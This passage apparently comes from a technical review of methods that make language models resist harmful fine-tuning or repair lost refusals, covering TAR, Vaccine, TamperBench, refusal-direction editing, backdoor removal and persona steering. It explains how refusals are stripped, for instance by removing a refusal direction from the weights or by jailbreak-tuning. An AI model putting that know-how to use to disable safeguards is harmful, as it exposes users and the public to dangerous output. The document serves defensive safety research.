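An attacker may be able to switch off refusal by removing one direction. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes that direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It resembles LAT with a fixed adversary, because the shift is known in advance and the training step doesn't have to search for it.

A model trained this way may learn to refuse through another direction, which an attacker can then find and remove as well. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore repeats the process. In each round, it identifies the model's current refusal mechanisms, disables all those found so far, and trains the model to refuse in a new way. This is meant to give the model several redundant mechanisms, so that losing one doesn't disable the rest. The starting model generates the training answers, both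 refusals and helpful replies. A damaged model can't supply the refusals, so repairing one this way would need the original model or another source.

Circuit breakers train the model without an adversary, moving its activations during harmful content away from their original values. This should leave the model unable to continue coherently even if an attacker gets past the refusal. A later variant, CRL, moves the activations for harmful prompts closer together, so that the model can't distinguish the prompts well enough to give a detailed answer.

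### Training against a simulated attack

Harmful fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which shifts its activations. If a layer computes *Wx* and fine-tuning adds Δ*W* to its weights, the output shifts by Δ*Wx*. In *Vaccine* (2024), Huang, Hu and Liu found that fine-tuning shifted activations on safety data further when the customer's data contained more harmful examples, so they trained the model to keep refusing under such shifts.

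Researchers often group Vaccine with methods that simulate an attack, but it trains against shifted activations and never carries out a harmful fine-tuning run. Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first pass finds the shift for each layer *l*,

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}L}{\lVert\nabla L(e_1,\dots,e_n)\rVert}$$

where *L* is the loss on refusals, *e_l* is the layer's output, *n* is the number of layers and ρ limits the combined length of the shifts. If two layers have gradients of length 3 and 4, their combined length is 5, so with ρ = 1 the layers receive shifts of 0.6 and 0.8. The second pass computes the loss with the shifts in place and updates the weights. Compared with ordinary safety training, Vaccine reduced harmful answers after partly harmful fine-tuning by up to 9.8%. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) shifts only selected layers, because storing gradients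 and shifts for all of them takes a lot of memory.

Booster does simulate an attack, though only one step of it. If *h*(θ) is the model's loss on harmful answers, Booster minimises

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\big[h(\theta) - h(\theta - \alpha\nabla h(\theta))\big]$$

The bracket measures how much better the model would get at giving harmful answers after one harmful training step of size α. For small α it is roughly α‖∇*h*(θ)‖², so Booster favours weights where the gradient on harmful data is small. But an attacker can take hundreds of steps, and a small gradient at the starting point doesn't guarantee small gradients later.

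TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates a longer run. Its objective has the general form

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(A_k(\theta)\big) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where *A_k*(θ) stands for the weights after *k* steps of harmful fine-tuning and *L*_retain measures the loss on harmless text. One training step goes as follows:

1. Copy the current weights.
2. Fine-tune the copy on harmful data. The original version of TAR takes 64 steps.
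3. Measure how badly the attacked copy does on safety data.
4. Update the original weights so that an attacked copy would do better, while preserving performance on harmless text.
5. Discard the copy and start again with a new simulated attack.

Training against bounded shifts covers every change up to a certain size. TAR has no such limit, but it trains only against the attacks it simulates. A real attacker can use different data, a different learning rate or a longer run. How quickly the protection erodes over a longer run is a separate question.

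### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues searched properly for effective attack settings. Their 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with ReFAT, circuit breakers, CRL, TAR and LAT, using weights released by the developers of each defence. Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless text, one with LoRA and the other on all the weights. Two more did the same with harmful data in English. Three used different kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", also with harmful data in English, which teach a model to comply with requests that have a particular framing. Another attack used harmful data in French, and the last optimised the embeddings of the prompt without changing the weights.

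For every fine-tuning attack on every model, the team tried 40 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, the chat template and the number of steps (up to 1,024). They kept the combination with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than one-tenth. The attack on embeddings ran with fixed settings because a search would have taken too much compute.

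Every model reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives, which presents harmful requests as educational, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Embedding attacks were fairly mild against models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

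An attacker who can try 40 settings cares about the worst case. The average matters more for a less persistent attacker, and a defence could lower it without lowering the worst case. The table compares the undefended model with the two defences that showed any improvement. The scores in its second row come from a different judge, a small model fine-tuned to imitate StrongREJECT grades, which generally gives lower scores.

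| | Undefended | CRL | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case StrongREJECT | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Average over malicious attacks, second judge | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Refusals after malicious attacks | 10% | 9–13% | 38% |
| MMLU-Pro before any attack | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.18 |

With the main judge, CRL and the undefended model both averaged 0.85 over malicious attacks. CRL did better after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 against the undefended model's 0.35, so it may be useful against accidental damage. With ReFAT, circuit breakers or LAT, refusal rates after malicious attacks were between 9% and 13%, about the same as without a defence.

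TAR nearly quadrupled the refusals that survived and roughly halved the average score from the second judge. Part of that lower score must come from weaker answers, because the extra refusals alone would lower the average from 0.76 to about 0.52, not 0.41. This calculation is crude, since the refusal figures come from the main judge. TAR's MMLU-Pro score was low partly because the model often wrote out an answer without its letter, but more lenient marking raised it only to 0.24. Few developers would accept that loss of ability for a model that an attacker can still bring to 0.76.

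The team also trained its own defended models, applying seven methods to each of three models with the settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL and two other methods left the average within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but their average after malicious attacks was still 0.70 or more.

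The defences mostly fail because the attacks in *TamperBench* are stronger than the ones the defences' developers had in mind. Hossain and colleagues checked their re-implementations by repeating some of the original tests, and the main methods worked there. Their version of Booster cut the StrongREJECT score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03, and their Targeted Vaccine gave a lower harmfulness rate than its developers had reported.

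Some of these defences help against a weaker attack. The team limited the attacker to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful, and tuned the defences against this attack. Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A simplified version of TAR, with one simulated step, lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the team returned to the full-strength attack, every score was at least 0.82. A company that filters its customers' data and limits the length of training might reasonably want this protection, but the developer of an open-weight model can't impose either condition.

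### When a defence makes harmless training more dangerous

Some defences can leave a model more vulnerable to attack than no defence. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports attack success rates after fine-tuning on entirely harmless medical or financial data. The model's rate before fine-tuning was 4.5%.

| | Medical data | Financial data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 14% | 81% |
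| RepNoise, another hardening method | 10% | 88.5% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| The paper's own method | 4% | 2% |

The proposed explanation is that Vaccine shifts activations in the direction that most increases the loss on the customer's task, which apparently pushes them towards harmful behaviour when the data contain no harmful examples. But in Huang, Hu and Liu's design, the shift increases the loss on refusals, and the developer applies it before any customer data arrive. If the experiment used Vaccine during the customer's fine-tuning, as the explanation implies, then the 99% comes from running Vaccine at the wrong stage with the wrong loss, and would not show that a model hardened as intended becomes so fragile.

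The result still matters in practice, because an adversary only helps if it attacks the right thing. The paper's own method trains the model to stay close to a frozen, safety-trained copy while an adversary pushes the model's answers away from the copy's. This gives the training a safety target even when the data contain nothing harmful. However, the method works during fine-tuning, so it doesn't repair a model that has already been harmfully fine-tuned.

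### Tests on models that were already damaged

Two studies come close to testing adversarial training as a repair. Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples and planted eight trojans, keywords that make the model produce a memorised nonsense string. They then trained it on 10,000 harmless examples while shifting its embeddings, shifting its fourth layer (latent adversarial training, or LAT), or adding random noise to that layer. In the experiment with data labelled as harmful or harmless, LAT made the model forget harmful text more effectively than embedding-space training did at the same performance on harmless text.

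The results for trojans were less consistent. LAT removed them better in one experiment and embedding-space training did better in the other, although both experiments used the same trojans. Under some settings, all three methods made a trojan stronger. The team measured the probability the model assigned to harmful text and did not count refusals. They also didn't test plain SFT, so the study can't show whether adding an adversary improves on it.

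Sheshadri and colleagues repaired five models that another team had trained to give harmful help when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. They used DPO with and without LAT, and never showed the models the real trigger. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer answers. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after DPO and to 2.78 after DPO with LAT. For the backdoor that was hardest to remove, it rose from −4.59 to −4.34 after DPO and to 0.00 after DPO with LAT. DPO alone made one of the five backdoors slightly stronger. Adding LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point.

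This is the most encouraging result for repair in the adversarial training literature. Even when the trigger is unknown, an adversary acting inside the model can produce an internal state like the one the trigger causes, and training can then correct it. The same approach might remove the conditional misalignment that survives fine-tuning on benign chats, though none of these studies tested this.

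None of these experiments repairs one copy of a model that lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning with plain SFT and another with adversarial training on the same refusals, then compares how often they refuse. Adversarial training may add little on plain requests, since plain SFT already reached 0% attack success in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The adversarial attack would also be unnecessary at first, because a badly damaged model complies without it. It would probably make sense to restore refusals with SFT, then add LAT and test the model on jailbreaks and on prompts that resemble the damaging data. The test would also need to measure over-refusal, because Sharma and Trivedi's LAT model refused many harmless requests.

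## Repair by editing weights and activations

The repairs covered so far all train the damaged model on examples. A defender can instead calculate a change to the model's weights or activations and apply it directly, often within minutes. Most of these edits involve comparing the damaged model with the original, so they are better suited to a company that has both models than to one that doesn't know where its model came from.

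### Finding the refusal direction

To compute a refusal direction, a researcher runs a model on harmful and harmless requests, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the two averages:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad d = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

If the activations average (5, 9) on harmful requests and (2, 5) on harmless ones, then the difference *r* is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing *r* by its length gives *d* = (0.6, 0.8). For any activation *h*, the product *d*ᵀ*h* measures how far *h* extends in the direction of *d*.

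Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for the refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure from Arditi and colleagues (2024) to choose among them. Removing a good candidate from the activations makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The procedure rejects candidates from the last fifth of the layers and those whose removal changes the model's behaviour on harmless requests too much. It needs only 128 requests of each kind to compute the candidates and 32 to choose between them.

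A defender can strengthen the direction while the model is running, either by adding a fixed amount of *d* to each activation or by multiplying the amount already there by 1 + *a*. Only the multiplication can go into the weight matrix. If a layer computes *h* = *Wx*, then

$$h + a\,d\,d^{\top}h = \left(W + a\,d\,d^{\top}W\right)x$$

so replacing *W* with *W′* = *W* + *a*·*d*·*d*ᵀ·*W* has the same effect and needs no extra code when the model runs. A fixed amount doesn't depend on *x*, so no change to *W* can reproduce it, although a separate bias term could.

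### What amplification can and can't do

In this example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, the direction is *d* = (0.6, 0.8), and *a* = 0.5. With the weights below, *d*ᵀ*W* is (2, 0), so the first input produces a refusal signal and the second produces none.

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = W + 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.6 & 4 \\ 1.8 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

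Suppose the model refuses whenever the signal along *d* is at least 1. The last column shows the result if the defender instead keeps *W* and adds a fixed 1·*d*.

| Request | Input | Signal with *W* | Signal with *W′* | Signal with fixed addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, undamaged model | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmful, signal weakened by fine-tuning | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
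| Harmless, but looks harmful | (0.35, 0.8) | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary harmless | (0.1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Harmful, signal lost | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Amplification makes the model refuse the weakened request again, but the model now also refuses the harmless request that looks harmful. Amplification has no effect on the harmful request in the last row, and a larger *a* wouldn't help, because the value it multiplies is zero. The fixed addition makes the model refuse that request, but it also makes the model refuse everything else.

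Amplification also can't make harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart. It multiplies the distance between the two groups and the spread within each group by the same factor, so *d′*, the measure of separation that Cao and colleagues used, stays the same. Amplification can only move more requests past the refusal threshold.

Setting *a* to −1 removes the direction entirely, because *d*ᵀ*W′* becomes (0, 0). If someone removes refusal this way, there is nothing left to amplify, so applying the formula again with any *a* returns the same weights. This repair seems better suited to models that have undergone harmless fine-tuning, which usually weakened the signal in Cao and colleagues' models without removing it.

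Glass and colleagues credit this formula to *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), but the update in that paper instead adds *a*·*d*·*w̄*ᵀ, where *w̄* is the average of the rows of *W*. In the example, *w̄* is (1.5, 0.5), so when *a* is 0.5, the request in the last row gains a signal of 0.25. This version can create a signal where there was none, but it responds to whatever the average row responds to, which may have nothing to do with harm.

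### Injecting the original model's direction

Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, adds the original model's refusal direction to a fine-tuned model without any training. It edits one layer's attention and MLP output weights:

$$W' = W + a\,r_1 r_1^{\top}\,\Pi W$$

Here *r*₁ is the direction from the original model, and Π keeps only the output patterns that are most active when the model processes harmful prompts. This is meant to make the edit respond strongly to harmful requests and hardly at all to others.

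The team tested the edit on five public models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat or Gemma-2-9B for medicine, law or finance. Each cell in the first four columns gives attack success before and after the edit. GCG searches for token strings that break refusal, and TAP uses another model to rewrite the request.

| | Plain requests | Harmful requests in the model's field | GCG | TAP | Change in false refusals | Largest fall on five general tests |
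|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | 22% → 0% | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | 58% → 0% | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | 28% → 0% | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | 8% → 10% | +1.3 | 5.0 |

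Scores on questions from each model's own field fell by no more than about two points. The evidence for protection against GCG is fairly strong, because the team ran the attack from scratch on the edited models.

The study offers only limited evidence of repair, though, because four of the five models already refused at least 99% of plain harmful requests. Only the Gemma finance model had clearly lost ordinary refusals, and none of the models had been deliberately trained on harmful data. The study measured false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions, few of which would look harmful, but the worked example suggests that harmless requests that look harmful are the ones at risk of being refused. The team also tuned the strength and the rank of Π separately for each model.

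It is also unclear whether Π does much to protect harmless requests, because for the Llama models it keeps more than half of the dimensions (2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096). The strengths were small, between 0.01 and 0.1. If *r*₁ had length 1, they would change the signal at one layer by roughly 1% to 10%, which could hardly take GCG from 66% to 1%. But the formula as written uses the direction before it is scaled to length 1, so its squared length presumably makes the edit much stronger.

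Chhabra and colleagues compared how much rival edits increased false refusals. Averaged over the five models, adding a fixed amount of the direction raised false refusals by 94 percentage points, the method from *Turning the Spell Around* raised them by 7.5, and SPECTRA raised them by 0.2. The 94-point rise is what we would expect from the worked example if the addition were too large. But the comparison doesn't include how well each rival restored refusals, so a weaker edit would look better.

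In the medical Llama model, an edit with the original model's direction and no Π cut GCG's success from 31% to 4%, but the same edit with the fine-tuned model's own direction cut it only to 25%. Fine-tuning had weakened the signal along each direction by about a quarter. Almost none of that loss came from the edited layer's weights; earlier layers were passing on less. The edit therefore compensated for damage in those earlier layers, much as *W′* does in the example, where *W* itself was never damaged.

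Han and Takahashi use the plain formula, without Π, and package the result as a small LoRA patch that a firm can attach to any model descended from the same original. Computing it takes a minute or two on one graphics card. In their audit, Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes had lost an average of 4.9 points on safety. The patch added 8.5 points, raising the average above the original model's. Over-refusal and general ability hardly changed, so the patch didn't recover the 9.5 points of general ability lost in fine-tuning.

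The main damage in the Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes was instead over-refusal. On average, they refused harmless requests 20.1 points more often than the original model, but they had not become less safe overall. A patch that strengthens refusal is an unlikely fix for over-refusal, yet it still raised the average over all four of the team's measures. Across different ways of computing the direction, the tradeoff between safety and over-refusal was sharper than on Llama.

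Han and Takahashi also checked whether fine-tuning had rotated the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between each model's direction and the original's ranged from 0.18, close to perpendicular, to 1.00 among the small Llama models. This similarity predicted the overall damage poorly, so a firm can't use it to decide which models need a patch. The tests used fixed prompts from the same benchmarks used to find the direction, and didn't include attacks optimised against the patched models.

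### Adding a safety vector

Instead of one direction in the activations, a defender can add a difference between two whole sets of weights. This method, RESTA, comes from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024). It treats the damaged weights as the sum of the original weights, a useful change for the task and a harmful change away from safety:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{damaged}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

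If γ equals λ, only the useful change remains. The defender obtains δ_safe by training a copy of the original on harmful data until the copy is unsafe, then subtracting the copy's weights from the original's. RESTA therefore needs the original's full weights and a set of harmful examples, but no data from the customer. It reduced harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after training all the weights.

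Nobody knows λ for a given model, so the defender must guess or tune γ. The method also assumes that all damage is in the same direction, which is doubtful because Leong and colleagues found that two kinds of harmful data damaged the same model's internals differently. *LSSF* (2026) builds the vector similarly but keeps only its low-rank part, on the theory that this part contains the safety-related change.

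### Moving weights back towards the original

Rollback returns some of the weights to, or towards, their original values. Returning all of them would restore the original model but erase what it learned for the customer's task, so the result depends on which weights are returned. *SLDR* (2026) scores each layer by whether it strengthens or weakens refusal. The repaired Llama 3.1 gave fewer harmful answers than the original model.

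*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) chooses which parts of the fine-tuning update to keep without using any safety data. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and splits each resulting matrix into pieces by singular value decomposition. For a square matrix, it keeps only the pieces whose singular value is more than about 2.86 times the median. If the values were 12, 5, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, it would keep only the first two. The theory is that the large pieces carry the task and the many small ones are noise that training had no reason to remove.

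The edit partly restored safety after harmless fine-tuning. Three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B refused 75.5%, 84.5% and 79.0% of harmful requests before the edit, and 84.0%, 87.5% and 84.0% after it. The original model refused about 88%. The edit also reduced over-refusal in one Qwen3.5-4B model from 15.6% to 4.0%. Another Qwen model refused 99.5% of harmful requests after medical training and 91.5% after the edit, slightly below the original's 95.0%.

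Deliberate harmful fine-tuning would probably defeat this method. Complying with harmful requests is then at least part of the task, so the harmful change should be among the large pieces that the edit keeps. This would fit with *LSSF*'s assumption that safety damage is low-rank, and with the low-rank refusal gradients that Zhang and colleagues measured. The method also can't do much for a model fine-tuned with LoRA. A LoRA update has only a few non-zero singular values, so the median and the threshold are both zero, and the edit keeps everything.

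*Safe LoRA* (2024) works on LoRA updates. For each layer, the defender subtracts the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the original aligned model, and builds a matrix that projects onto the difference. If projecting the customer's update changes it a lot, the defender uses the projected version instead. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that this requires only the two sets of weights, with no data or training. The publicly released base and aligned models aren't always good enough, however. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges selected layers with those of a safe model, found that an off-the-shelf instruct model did not suffice for Qwen-2.

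In *Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the projection to individual neurons instead of whole layers. They use a hundred harmful prompts and a hundred ordinary ones to pick the neurons that matter only for the harmful ones. After harmless fine-tuning of a Llama 3 model on Alpaca, changing 5.4% of the parameters this way lowered the average harmfulness score from 2.94 to 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10. Safe LoRA lowered it to 1.55. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the neuron-level projection lowered the score from 3.95 to 1.94 and reduced accuracy only from 54.2% to 53.2%.

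"Projection" may be the wrong word for what this edit does. With *V* for the aligned weights minus the base weights, the published matrix is

$$C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\dim V}$$

A true projection leaves anything already inside its subspace unchanged, but *C* can shrink it. If the dimension were 2 and alignment had changed one output by 0.3 and the other by 0.1, *C* would shrink the customer's update to 4.5% of its size in the first output and 0.5% in the second. In a real model the dimension is in the thousands, so *C* would leave almost nothing. The edit would then nearly roll back the chosen neurons, and it may work for that reason.

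The method is "continual" because the defender can repeat it for new kinds of harm, skipping neurons that an earlier round has already changed. Each round needed fewer new changes, down to 0.75% of the parameters for terrorism. The privacy score from a GPT-4o judge stayed well below its starting point throughout. But attack success on privacy, measured by searching for refusal phrases, was 34% before any projection, 14% after the first and 36% after the last. The model may have learned to give harmless answers without refusing, or the later rounds may have undone part of the first round's effect.

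### Pruning and transplanting

*Antidote* (2024) removes the weights that matter most for producing harmful answers. The defender finds them by running the damaged model on a set of harmful examples, then sets them to zero in one step. The method needs nothing from the original model, which is unusual among these methods, and the defender doesn't have to know how the customer trained. But it may make the model worse at writing harmful answers without making it refuse, and it also deletes weights used for both harmful answers and the customer's task.

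Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, replace damaged neurons with healthy ones. They first make an exaggerated version of the original by extending the step from supervised safety training to preference training:

$$W_e = (1+\beta)W_a - \beta W_0$$

where *W*₀ are the LoRA weights after SFT and *W_a* those after preference training. A weight that went from 0.3 to 0.5 would become 0.6 with β at 0.5. They then find the neurons that matter most for safety, check in which layers these have drifted furthest from the exaggerated version, and copy them over in those layers. The defender needs weights from two stages of the original's safety training. A developer has these, but a firm that downloads a model usually doesn't.

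Yi and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B their own safety training, then deliberately damaged it by fine-tuning it on a thousand examples of a sentiment task, of which 1% to 30% were harmful. Harmful answers averaged 61.1% without a repair, 53.1% with Safe LoRA and 22.8% with the transplant, and task accuracy stayed at about 95%. On school mathematics with 5% harmful data, the transplant cut harmful answers from 53.2% to 15.4%, and accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%. Safe LoRA cut harmful answers only to 45.0% and nearly halved accuracy.

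The result depended heavily on the original safety training. Harmful answers fell to between 17.0% and 31.9% in models with preference training, but only from 53.3% to 46.6% in a model trained with SFT alone. Yi and colleagues conclude that SFT builds weaker safety neurons, but there may be a simpler explanation. If *W_a* and *W*₀ are the same SFT weights, the formula returns them unchanged, so there is no exaggerated version to copy from.

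### Correcting representations and steering personas

SSRD corrects the damaged model's internal representations towards safe ones, which are most naturally taken from the original model. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, its results depended heavily on the chat template.

Persona steering targets emergent misalignment rather than lost refusals. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, to compare models trained on subtly bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field. They picked about 30 features per model from those that differed most, then added or subtracted one feature at every token as the misaligned model answered.

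| Model trained on bad medical advice | Feature strengthened | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% → 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% → 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% → 1.3% |

Subtracting a feature for megalomaniac declarations also brought Gemma 2 close to 1% in all three fields tested. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair. The features that most easily made an aligned model misaligned were not reliably the best ones to subtract, and in Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest one failed to repair the model across fields. Steering didn't make the answers more coherent.

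Each rate comes from eight questions with 30 answers each, so 1.3% is three answers, and picking the best of many features on so few questions inflates the result. Vetter and colleagues showed that random features almost never cause misalignment, but they don't report whether such features can also reverse it. The method needs an autoencoder for the particular model and two fine-tuned models to compare. It uses the original model only as the starting point for fine-tuning the well-behaved one. Whether this kind of steering would restore refusals is untested.

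### Refusal can return while the edit stays

Glass and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which training may repair the damage done by an edit. They removed or reduced the refusal direction in the weights of five models, then gave each model two kinds of ordinary further training, neither meant to restore refusals. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

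| | Original | Direction edited out | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The SFT data were 262,144 general instruction examples, and the team estimates that about 0.1% of them were refusals. That is roughly 260 refusals over 1,024 updates, or one every four updates. *When Safety Routing Breaks* needed only ten refusals, but it used them without mixing in other data, and its models were less damaged.

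The table does not show that SFT repairs refusal better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the columns because the two methods used different data and settings. RLHF ran for about 420 updates at a tenth of SFT's learning rate, and the models learned from their own answers, few of which were refusals.

When SFT followed refusal removal, it restored about 1.0% of the strength that the edit had changed, with a maximum of 1.9%. The average across all the experiments was lower, at 0.4%, but half of those runs edited the length of answers instead of refusal. SFT therefore restored most of the refusals while reversing very little of the change to the weights. The repair in the earlier two-signal example pushed the weights straight back to where they were, but real repairs evidently don't have to.

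This is encouraging for SFT, which can work where amplification can't. The team had removed the direction completely from the three Llama models, so amplifying it would have done nothing. But the recovery was incomplete. Even SOLAR, which appears to have recovered fully, ended at 0.62, while an unedited copy rose to 0.79 after the same SFT. And removing one direction does much simpler damage than harmful fine-tuning, which also teaches the model to give harmful answers.

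The study is also evidence against the idea that refusal is just one direction. The original models did depend on that direction, since removing it nearly abolished refusal. But their refusals then returned without the direction's old weight pattern. Lee and colleagues' experiment provides similar evidence, since restoring only the refusal direction in a damaged Llama-3.1-8B brought back little refusal.

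Glass and colleagues suspect that the retrained models refuse without using the removed direction, but they didn't test this, and their measurements are also consistent with another explanation. SFT changed the weights along the old direction about 2.5 times as much as along a random one. Nearly all of that change was perpendicular to the original weight pattern, so it didn't count as undoing the edit. However, a small new pattern that responds specifically to harmful requests could still send a refusal signal along the same direction. Removing the direction a second time would show which explanation is right, because the retrained models would stop refusing again if they still used it.

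## What further fine-tuning does to a defended model

Glass and colleagues' models regained refusals through training that was not meant to restore them, but further training can also remove refusals. The risk is greatest once the weights are public, because the developer has already committed to one defence and whoever fine-tunes the model next decides how long to train.

Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer can't win by training for longer, because the attacker chooses last and can always train for longer still. They borrow a rule from older research on adversarial attacks, which is to check that doubling the attacker's effort doesn't raise the success rate, because few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning have mostly tested them against an attack of fixed length.

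Most of this evidence concerns hardening. It matters for repair because attackers can also fine-tune a repaired model after its owner releases it, and the model's restored refusals are usually its only protection.

### Fifteen defences and their limits

Zloczower and colleagues classify fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025. Of the fifteen, twelve are "anchoring" defences, which are meant to stop harmful training from working. The other three are "self-destruction" defences, which let the model learn to comply but are meant to make it lose its general ability in the process. All fifteen start from an ordinary loss for safe and useful answers and add one of four kinds of protection.

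| Protection | What it covers | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Changes to weights or activations up to some size | Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | The model's representations of harmful text at release | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | One or more simulated steps of harmful training | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling | A trained link between harmful learning and loss of ability | SEAM, SDD |

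The fifteenth, KT-IPA, combines information removal with look-ahead. LoX strengthens the main directions of the weight change from safety training. MLAC is a forerunner of TAR, and AntiDote (unrelated to the pruning method Antidote) trains against generated LoRA patches.

Each kind of protection covers only a limited attacker. Suppose a defence guarantees refusals as long as an attack moves the weights a total distance of less than 1, and each step of the attack moves them by 0.01. If all the steps point the same way, the guarantee no longer applies after 100 steps. The model might still refuse after that, so the limit shows only that protection could fade with longer training.

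### Seventy-two longer attacks

To test whether the protection fades, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The six were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. VAA disturbs the weights during safety training and focuses on the examples where the model does worst. SAM-unlearning suppresses harmful answers in a way that small weight changes shouldn't undo.

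They then trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three epochs (3,375 steps), once at each of three learning rates. This took 72 runs, plus 12 on undefended models. At 21 checkpoints in each run, they measured the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new harmful prompts and accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they began, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three epochs, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528. The table gives some of the other runs at the highest learning rate.

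| | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at end | Ability at release | Ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | – | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | – | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The Vaccine run is the worst for the defender, because the model became more capable as it became more harmful. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing, so the attacker ended up with a nearly useless model. Only VAA on Zephyr clearly resisted the attack, with harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate. But even before the attack, that model was much less accurate than the undefended Zephyr, at 0.425 against 0.664.

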